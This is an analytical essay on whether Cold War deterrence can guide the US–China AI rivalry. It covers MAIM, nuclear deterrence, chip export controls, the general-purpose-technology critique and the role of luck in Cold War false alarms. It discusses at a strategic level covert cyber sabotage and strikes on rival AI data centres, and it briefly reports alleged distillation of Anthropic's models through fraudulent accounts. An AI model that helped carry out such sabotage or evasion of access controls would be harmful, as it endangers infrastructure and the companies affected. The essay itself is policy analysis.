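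The two sides also disagree about whether vulnerability is desirable. Cold War strategists wanted even the enemy's weapons to be safe from attack, but under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects exposed. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of MAD.

Adding *s*, the chance that an attack works, to the calculation shows why he wants the opposite. A government now strikes only if *s* × *q* × *D* exceeds *C*. With *D* at 100 and *C* at 20, cutting *s* from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold for *q* from 0.2 to 0.4, and misreading the data centre no longer leads to war. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", each government would hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, promise not to attack the other's, and keep its own research strong enough not to fall far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026),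 another RAND paper, draws on the same Cold War experience. It proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

One difference between missiles and AI projects supports the case for MAIM. A missile in a hardened silo can sit unused without upsetting the balance, but a hardened AI project keeps improving, and a rival that can no longer interrupt it may conclude that a breakout is coming. The rival might therefore strike before the hardening is finished, so the months when a country is moving its data centres out of reach could be the most dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest only on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Resilience therefore looks like the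 better policy if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, but if a sudden breakout is possible, protecting the projects would first remove a rival's milder ways of stopping it.

A government could also try to make its own success less frightening, which would reduce *D*. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If such assurances cut *D* from 100 to 50, the threshold at a cost of 20 would double to 0.4, which has the same effect as halving the chance that a strike works. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep a large share of American AI chips in a country outside Washington's control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

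Patell and Guest acknowledge that promises may not last. A country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may have much less to lose once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. An aggressive government could also pretend to cooperate until it had the upper hand, and leaders change. Patell and Guest think restraint would probably fail if Beijing were certain both that the United States would gain total superiority and that it wanted to use it. But real governments are likely to be much less certain, and modest reassurance may then be enough to keep them from attacking.

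### Does the nuclear balance already prevent an attack?

The United States and China can already destroy much of each other with nuclear weapons, so perhaps *C* is high enough without any new doctrine. *C* is the cost of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that a strike on data centres would lead to one, plus smaller costs. Suppose a nuclear war would cost 1,000 on the same scale and the smaller costs are zero. If a leader puts the chance of escalation at 2 per cent, *C* is 20. At 9 per cent it is 90, and the error that caused an attack in the first case would no longer cause one. Nobody knows which estimate an anxious president would make.

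*D* may be larger than 100 as well. If a leader thinks a rival's breakout would be as bad as losing a nuclear war, *D* is also 1,000. The threshold is then only 0.09 even if *C* is 90, so a government that started at 0.1 would attack. Patell and Guest warn that a state fearing for its existence might accept the risk of nuclear war to stop a breakout.

The answer depends heavily on whether superintelligence could neutralize nuclear weapons, a question that *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) also takes up. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might. Patell and Guest think this is far from clear, because the winner of the race would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. If the loser kept enough missiles that could survive an attack, the winner might be much richer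 and better armed but could not simply dictate terms. Unlike MAIM, secure nuclear forces already exist, and they make attacking a rival's AI project both riskier and less necessary.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely overall, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, MAIM puts too much emphasis on attacks by the country that is behind. A state that already had AGI might expect a war to do it less damage, and it would have a monopoly to protect.

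American analysts are nonetheless discussing the option openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes notes that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). According to the French technology site Developpez.com (2026), he also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes does not treat AGI as an automatic route to dominance, or as the main goal of China's AI community, which makes *q* and *D* smaller than the talk of bombing might suggest. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) covered the report in September 2026 under a headline that included the words "reckless in the extreme",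 and complained that a technology that did not yet exist had become a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure.

Even if nuclear weapons deter most open attacks, some remain possible. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has made no such promise. An American planner who believed the pledge might expect a conventional raid on China to bring only a conventional reply, but a Chinese planner could not assume the same of the United States. Data centres in third countries are even easier targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target such sites to harm a rival.

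A war over something else would weaken the deterrent further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Once the two countries were fighting, an attack on data centres would add less to the cost, so *C* would fall when each side was most suspicious.

Nuclear deterrence is weakest against covert sabotage. Stokes writes that cyberattacks on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and few governments would risk their cities over a corrupted training run. Suppose covert sabotage works half the time and has an expected cost of only 4. With *D* at 100, the threshold is 0.08, so a government with the original estimate of 0.1 would go ahead with the sabotage, however stable the nuclear balance.

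The record so far only partly fits this view. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had got into US infrastructure networks. Patell and Guest suggest that Beijing may already have some ability to cut power to important American military data centres. Nuclear weapons did not keep the hackers out. The hackers have not turned off the power, though perhaps only because they have had no reason to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on AI data centres, which is probably true of both countries.

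Covert attacks would also make crisis channels, which others who draw on the Cold War recommend, less useful. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. That may be true of deterrence, but crises are harder to manage when the victim does not know who is responsible. A company whose training run failed for ordinary technical reasons might suspect the rival government, and its own government might retaliate for an attack that never happened. If an AI system did damage in China and an American official called to say that it had malfunctioned, the Chinese official would have to consider sabotage, because malfunctions are what MAIM's saboteurs try to cause.

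## The view that the AI rivalry is too different for the Cold War to guide it

Both the hotline proposals and MAIM start from the nuclear standoff, and MAIM treats a data centre much as Cold War planners treated a missile field. Many scholars think this comparison is wrong because AI is not a weapon. They call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that finds uses in almost every part of an economy, like electricity or the combustion engine. Armies use electricity too, but people don't usually call its spread an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works by scholars who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that even they tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition overall, though they accept that one could happen in military uses of AI.

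### What there is to win

Nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, since even a few old, crude bombs change how other states treat the country that has them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI is more like aircraft carriers or machine guns, whose value depends on how well they perform.

Much of that value comes from ordinary use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Wang, in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread new technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. Suppose country A's best models raise the output of a job by 10 per cent and country B's by 9 per cent. If A's companies use them in a fifth of all jobs and B's in two-fifths, A's economy gains 2 per cent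 and B's gains 3.6 per cent, even though A has the better models.

It isn't obvious whether the US or China is better at spreading new technology. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding discusses why China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a growing worry in Washington that China could still be the first to use AI on an industrial scale, helped by cheap or free open-weight models.

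In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because a race has a finish line. The space race more or less ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson see no such endpoint in AI, where each advance gives its owner a temporary edge and then spreads. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want that should say so. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five contests, including those to innovate, to adopt AI for national security, to spread it through the economy and to shape the AI systems that other countries use. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another, so the two governments have no single balance to agree on.

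The argument that the AI race has no finish line weakens the comparison with the space race more than the one with the nuclear arms race, which had no finish line either. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out. The superpowers' rivalry became more stable once assured retaliation left neither with any hope of winning a nuclear war. The claim that nobody can win at AI is close to that Cold War lesson.

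Leads in AI also shrink quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 alone helped competitors by showing them that the approach worked. Asia Society reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening controls on chips. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chips, because they depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a research paper.

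A sudden breakout to superintelligence would undo much of this argument. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might have an all-or-nothing value, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a self-improving system would gain a permanent lead. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it, and rivals to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. But their best evidence that rivals catch up quickly comes from models that companies sell. Rivals would learn less from a self-improving system that a company kept to itself, unless they stole it. The general-purpose argument is therefore persuasive about AI in the economy, but it can't rule out the sudden breakout that worries MAIM's supporters.

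### The same model in hospitals, banks and armies

People who think the Cold War can guide the AI rivalry usually point out that nuclear technology had peaceful uses too, and governments still managed to regulate it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, answer that nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and military uses. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel, so the United States can help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy on condition that they avoid the steps that produce these materials. AI has no equivalent step to forbid. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that drafts a company's emails could write disinformation.

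Proponents of this view make the line between civilian and military nuclear technology sound clearer than it was. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can, with more work, make bomb fuel, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025 after years of argument about which of the two Iran intended to make. AI differs from nuclear technology here only by degree, but the difference matters because inspectors could at least look for enriched uranium, while the same model file may be safe in a hospital and dangerous in a laboratory.

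The treaties between Washington and Moscow almost entirely avoided the problem of restricting civilian technology, because they limited missiles, bombers and warheads, which have little civilian use. A cap on the compute for training AI models would restrict drug research and fraud detection as well as military planning, and each government would have to defend it at home to people with no interest in the military balance. It would also conflict with the condition that Cai sets for China, that neither government may use AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI.

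A limit on a particular use of AI would sacrifice fewer of its benefits. For example, banks could still use AI if it were removed from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Hatz describes a proposal, based on the 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart so that inspectors could later check them. That seems feasible for a system built into a missile or a drone, but it is much harder for a general model that soldiers and shopkeepers use through the same website.

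### Trading with the rival

The American and Soviet economies had few ties. Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union through a joint committee, CoCom, and neither superpower needed the other's factories. Grain was the main exception. When President Carter cut off most American grain sales in 1980 to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan, it bought more from other countries.

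The chip trade ties the United States and China together much more closely than trade tied the Cold War rivals. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with Dutch machines, and Chinese companies want to buy them. Washington bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon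 has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

Few of these chips arrived. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing also had a say over imports, and analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought it was allowing limited purchases to relieve a shortage of training capacity while still aiming for self-sufficiency. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

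In November Nvidia stopped the shipments. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the previous quarter at 2.4 billion dollars. Nvidia reported total revenue of 115.8 billion dollars for that quarter, so the licensed sales made up about 2 per cent.

The two sides explain the thin trade differently. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China, which he said was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. Fudan University blames the American terms. The January rule gives the US government a share of the revenue and sends the chips through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials fear they could be tampered with. Both explanations are probably partly right. Nvidia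 and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips if they had expected no customers, so the reluctance seems to have come more from Beijing than from Chinese companies. Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025.

### Who is the adversary?

In Waltz's account of the Cold War, each superpower knew whom it had to deter. Washington and Beijing know that today too, but Washington is much less sure than it was in 1960 which of its rival's activities are hostile. The Kennedy administration knew that the missiles in Cuba were weapons. An American official who sees BYD buy 4,000 AI chips has to ask what they are for, and the answer may be that BYD wants them for cars and that the Chinese army could benefit later.

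American and Chinese AI companies are as entangled as the two countries' trade. DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. American and Chinese researchers also write papers together. Some of the borrowing is unwelcome. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of sending its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. In the Cold War this would have counted as espionage, but the accused companies were also, in a sense, Anthropic's customers.

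Trade divides governments internally as well. On 16 November the Commerce Department closed a gap in its rules that had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Operators abroad must now identify the end users of their services. Bessent had just accused the department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating over Nvidia chips. President Trump said he understood both sides. In 1962 a Soviet analyst could usually assume that an American move against Moscow reflected settled policy, but a Chinese analyst in 2026 has to consider whether a new chip rule reflects hostility, a quarrel between two cabinet secretaries, or embarrassment about a scandal at Nvidia.

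### Does trade restrain or provoke?

Trade may make the rivalry harder to read, but it might also make fighting too expensive. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. This remark is the best evidence of restraint in these events, but it is weak because Trump was defending a colleague, and the Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account, saying Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

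Trump left for Asia on the day the new chip rule took effect, and three days later he and Xi Jinping had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), they had already extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027 and set up a Board of Trade, with a 30-billion-dollar framework for cutting tariffs. The relationship was stable in Schelling's sense because it absorbed a shock, though a chip rule is a much smaller shock than a false missile warning.

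Waltz thought that close economic ties gave great powers more to quarrel about, and that the United States and the Soviet Union were safer for having few. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, a few months after an American embargo cut off most of its oil. Trade seems to restrain governments while they expect it to continue, but the prospect of losing it seems to frighten them.

By that standard, the chip trade is moving in a bad direction. American controls give Beijing a reason to make its own chips, and every Chinese chip that replaces an American one leaves both sides with less to lose from a rupture. American AI companies still depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but if China could no longer buy TSMC's best chips and learned to manage without them, it would have less to lose from a war that destroyed those factories. Slower Chinese progress may still be worth that risk to Washington,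 but Americans who support the controls should count it as a drawback.

### "Cold War mentality" and "strategic stability"

Chinese officials have long criticized "Cold War mentality," and Xi's 2022 Global Security Initiative calls on all countries to reject it. The officials use the phrase for alliances formed against a rival and for the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Waltz thought this belief made the superpowers safer because it kept each alert to the other's moves. To Beijing, it looks like a reason for the United States to oppose whatever China does.

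Fudan University makes the same complaint about chips, saying Washington follows a "binary logic" of preserving American dominance and stopping China from catching up. On this view, the H200 licences let American companies earn money in China without giving China a supply it could rely on, so they did not soften US policy.

Beijing has an interest in saying this because it wants the controls lifted, but Cold War history gives the complaint some support. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it. One of the studies Hatz reviewed attributes the rejection to Moscow's belief that the plan would lock in America's lead, and concludes that AI proposals that freeze one country's advantage will not look fair to its rival. Chinese officials who distrust an American offer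 of AI safety rules may therefore be drawing the correct lesson from the Cold War, even as they object to the comparison.

Beijing has also adopted the Cold War term "strategic stability". At their May 2026 summit, Trump and Xi endorsed "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and Xi called building it an unprecedented undertaking when they met again in November. Xi seems to mean the relationship as a whole, including trade, summits and the management of disputes, which is the broad usage that Acton wanted to narrow. An American arms-control official and a Chinese diplomat could therefore both endorse "strategic stability" without agreeing on much.

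The United States and China might also disagree about whether the term "AI superpowers" makes them equals. Fudan University took Bessent's announcement that "the two AI superpowers" would start talking as the first public American admission that China was a peer, but Bessent said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead.

### Bad tools or a bad name

Critics of the Cold War comparison argue that Cold War tools will not work on AI, and that talk of an arms race or a new Cold War does damage whatever tools governments choose. These two claims need separate evidence.

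The case against reusing Cold War tools for AI is strongest for those meant to keep a technology out of other countries' hands. AI Frontiers argues against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency relies on the technology needing scarce materials like enriched uranium, and AI Frontiers finds nothing in AI that governments can control as tightly, since smugglers have moved restricted chips and anyone can copy software. Counting weapons by satellite would also work poorly for AI, because AI systems are hard to see from outside and private companies own most of them.

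Cold War tools that governed behaviour apply better to AI. Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear analogy for most purposes but recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a model. Under it, the US and Soviet navies accepted rules about dangerous manoeuvres and gave notice of some of them. Because the agreement limited what captains did with their ships rather than the ships themselves, it did not go out of date when the ships improved. Klyman and Piliero would adapt it to give notice of AI incidents and large training runs. Xiao and her colleagues at Tsinghua also want emergency contact points. They can support these without believing in a new Cold War, because a hotline works the same way whether the problem is with a weapon or a banking system.

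The case against calling the rivalry a race rests on how people act when they believe they are in one. Arbel and Tokson think the belief can make itself true. If Washington spends heavily because it expects China to race, Beijing sees the spending and responds, and Washington takes the response as proof. They quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials may be trying to win a race that China has not entered.

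This worry dates back to at least 2019, when a Carnegie Endowment commentary called AI a collective Rorschach test and traced the race story to American insecurity. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) links comparisons with the nuclear arms race to pressure for lower safety standards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT came out, Biden administration officials came to fear that AGI would arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. It says the policy of using chips as a chokepoint grew from that fear.

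Transformer's account doesn't fully fit the timeline. The first sweeping American chip controls came in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT's release, so fear of a race to AGI may have hardened the policy but did not start it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees a barely controlled race between two superpowers in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, with little sign of arms control. If he is right, gentler language would not slow either country much. Nobody has measured how much the label adds to what two wary governments with large AI industries would do anyway.

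Critics of the comparison mostly object to the half of the Cold War when leaders still expected to win. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares the Trump administration's approach to AI with the space race and the nuclear build-up, which officials remember as American victories. The hotline and the arms treaties came when leaders on both sides had stopped expecting to win. Hatz notes that policymakers already use the nuclear analogy, so scholars are unlikely to talk them out of it. Scholars may have a better chance of changing which part of the Cold War policymakers remember.

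## The view that luck did much of the work in the Cold War

The superpowers avoided fighting each other for about 45 years, but it is much harder to show that the balance of weapons, the hotline and the habits of crisis management were the reason. People who want to borrow from the Cold War usually assume that these mechanisms kept the peace. Some scholars think the superpowers were luckier than strategists like to admit, and others think they would have stayed at peace even without nuclear deterrence.

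### Why the superpowers never fought

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the Cold War "the long peace" in a 1986 article, which International Policy Digest quotes as calling it the century's longest stretch of great-power stability. E-International Relations explains that Gaddis meant the system had stayed stable, not that it had been free of violence. He gave much of the credit to the two-power structure and the fear of nuclear war, and some to satellites and unwritten rules of conduct between the rivals. If he is right, much about the Cold War is worth copying.

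In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist John Mueller (1988) argued that nuclear weapons were not needed to prevent a third world war, which was already unattractive in 1945, after the second had killed some 50 million people. Horror at the First World War had not prevented the second, but this time the only countries able to start another were two victors who were fairly content with what they held. Soviet doctrine also favoured revolution and subversion over outright conquest. And Stalin knew how much American factories could produce, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots. If he had seized Western Europe, he would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the United States from mobilising against him.

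The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* points out that nobody can prove or disprove a claim about a world without the bomb. It adds that the effects of nuclear weapons were not in doubt, which made governments less tempted to gamble on surprising the enemy. Mueller's own history supports this point. By his account, the governments that started both world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition, and it is hard to be so hopeful about a war fought with hydrogen bombs.

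Mueller thought the peace was so solid that nuclear weapons neither created it nor seriously threatened it. The case for luck comes from Scott Sagan, another political scientist, whose 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* examined how the American military handled its nuclear forces. Sagan drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will sometimes combine in ways its designers did not foresee. A more optimistic school holds that good training and backup systems can make even very dangerous technology reliable. In the files, Sagan found a long series of near-accidents with nuclear weapons, which had looked like the optimists' best example.

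### Three alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

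Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a test program simulating an attack had reached the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce how it happened. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one.

The alarm went no further because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Officers noticed the mismatch within a minute, and a conference of duty officers declared the alarm false in less than six minutes. The most famous detail of the episode may belong to a different alarm. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning and was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when a last call told him it was a false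 alarm. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip caused another alarm. The hour fits the June alarm, which began at 2.26 a.m., but Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November.

The second alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system about a year old reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the alarm was false. In the account in Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the system showed only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be far larger. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. Brookings suggests that another officer might well have thought five missiles were aimed at the Soviet leadership.

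Miles's 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, based largely on archives in the former Soviet bloc, portrays Petrov as less of a lone saviour. The General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his judgement that the warning was false, which Miles takes as a sign that it did not expect an American attack. That is a fair inference about the generals' mood, but it doesn't tell us what they would have done if a more frightened officer had passed the warning on as real.

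Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the usual account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs that Soviet forces were going on alert and advised against a matching American alert. In a 1989 memorandum, he wrote that the alert issued by one Soviet air army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" (National Security Archive, 2025). The State Department had recently deleted the memorandum from its official history without public notice.

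Perroots's warning led a presidential advisory board to investigate. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the board's 1990 report, which drew on more than 75 interviews. The board thought the exercise might have put relations on a "hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how Soviet thinking had changed and he had acted on instinct.

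Miles found very little fear among Soviet leaders. Most accounts of the scare go back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, and their best spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have been most alert. At its next meeting, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed domestic business.

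Miles is probably right that Able Archer did not bring the world to the brink of nuclear war, since a Soviet first strike needed the Politburo's involvement. But that doesn't answer Perroots's worry about what could have followed if American aircraft had gone on alert in response. No rule or guidance prevented an officer in his position from recommending such an alert, and two senior CIA officials, replying to his memorandum, accepted that another officer might have done so, with "serious escalatory consequences".

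### What 45 quiet years can prove

Miles remarks that historians know of so few nuclear scares that reinterpreting one changes their view of the whole subject. There is even less evidence for explaining the peace itself, because there was only one superpower rivalry and it ended without a nuclear war.

If the chance of nuclear war was *r* every year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one was (1 − *r*)⁴⁵.

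| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 45 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

The years without war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but weak evidence for choosing between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Someone who first thought those two equally likely should now be only about 60 per cent confident in the lower figure. Over a century, though, the chance of war would be about 10 per cent at the lower yearly risk and 63 per cent at the higher.

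The risk was not the same every year. Much of it probably fell in a few weeks, such as those of the Cuban missile crisis, when, as Robert McNamara put it, both sides "absolutely lucked out" (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in War*). This makes the effective sample smaller still. The record is also biased, because a nuclear war would have left few historians to study it. Those who do study the record will therefore tend to find a peaceful one, however dangerous the period was.

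Researchers also can't tell from one rivalry which of its features kept the peace. After the hotline opened in 1963, no crisis was as dangerous as the Cuban one. But missile submarines and hardened silos were spreading at about the same time, and the Cuban crisis had just frightened both governments. Any of these could explain the calmer years. If there had been a dozen superpower rivalries, some with hotlines and some without, researchers could compare them.

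### Did the safeguards work?

The American government answered worries like Sagan's by arguing that each alarm ended because the safeguards worked. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made this case after the 1979 alarm in a memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. He admitted that there had been several errors, but told the president that "the system corrects errors" before they compound dangerously.

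*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980) provides the best evidence for Brown's view. The two senators investigated the alarms of June 1980, when the faulty chip put the digit 2 where the count of incoming missiles should have shown zeros. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America. Only four reached the next stage, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the last, which would have brought in the president. The system used satellites that sense the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile, so officers could use one kind of sensor to catch errors in the other. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war.

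These figures are good reason to be cautious about saying that only luck kept a faulty chip from starting a war. But they have the same statistical problem. The yearly risk of war by false alarm is the number of serious alarms in a year multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. Four serious alarms in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. If one in 1,000 led to war, the risk would be about 0.3 per cent a year. If one in 100 did, it would be 2.7 per cent. Four alarms without a war are almost equally likely in either case.

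Engineers who face this problem with nuclear reactors break the path to an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Hellman favours doing the same for nuclear deterrence, but warns that the method doesn't transfer directly, because crises vary in severity while a part like a cooling pump either works or has failed.

The safeguards passed their tests on fairly calm days. Sagan pointed out that the 1979 alarm could have gone worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater's list shows that an overlap with a missile test was possible. One of their four serious alarms, on 15 March 1980, came from four missiles that a Soviet crew had fired from near the Kuril Islands as training. If the crew had fired them during the November 1979 alarm, the sensors would have detected real missiles.

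Some invented numbers show how much a political crisis could affect whether an officer believes a false alarm. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis severe enough that the chance of attack on a given night is one in 100, that rises to about 91 per cent. An officer who reasons correctly will dismiss the first alarm and believe the second, even if the same faulty chip caused both.

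Sagan also thought the military was reluctant to learn, because it blamed cheap parts and careless individuals instead of its own design of the system. The record on this is mixed. After November 1979 NORAD no longer connected its test computer to the live system without warning, and in June 1980 it launched no fighters. It got a separate test facility that September. But on 6 June, while looking for the cause of the 3 June alarm, NORAD ran its live system in the same configuration and set the alarm off again, and bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week.

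The safeguards probably did a good deal to prevent nuclear war, but how severely they were tested depended on luck. Both safeguards and luck played a part in Petrov's case. Soviet planners had deliberately put a person between the warning satellites and the generals, but nobody had chosen Petrov for his scepticism.

### Copying the tools without the outcome

If this view is right, the United States and China could adopt every Cold War safeguard and still go to war. Suppose the old safeguards left a 1 per cent yearly risk of war, and AI made dangerous false alarms ten times as common. If the two governments handled each alarm as well as the superpowers did, their chance of avoiding war for 45 years would fall from 64 per cent to about 1 per cent. No one knows whether AI will make false alarms more common, and it might also catch them sooner. But the risk of war would depend as much on how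 often the two countries needed their crisis tools as on how good those tools were.

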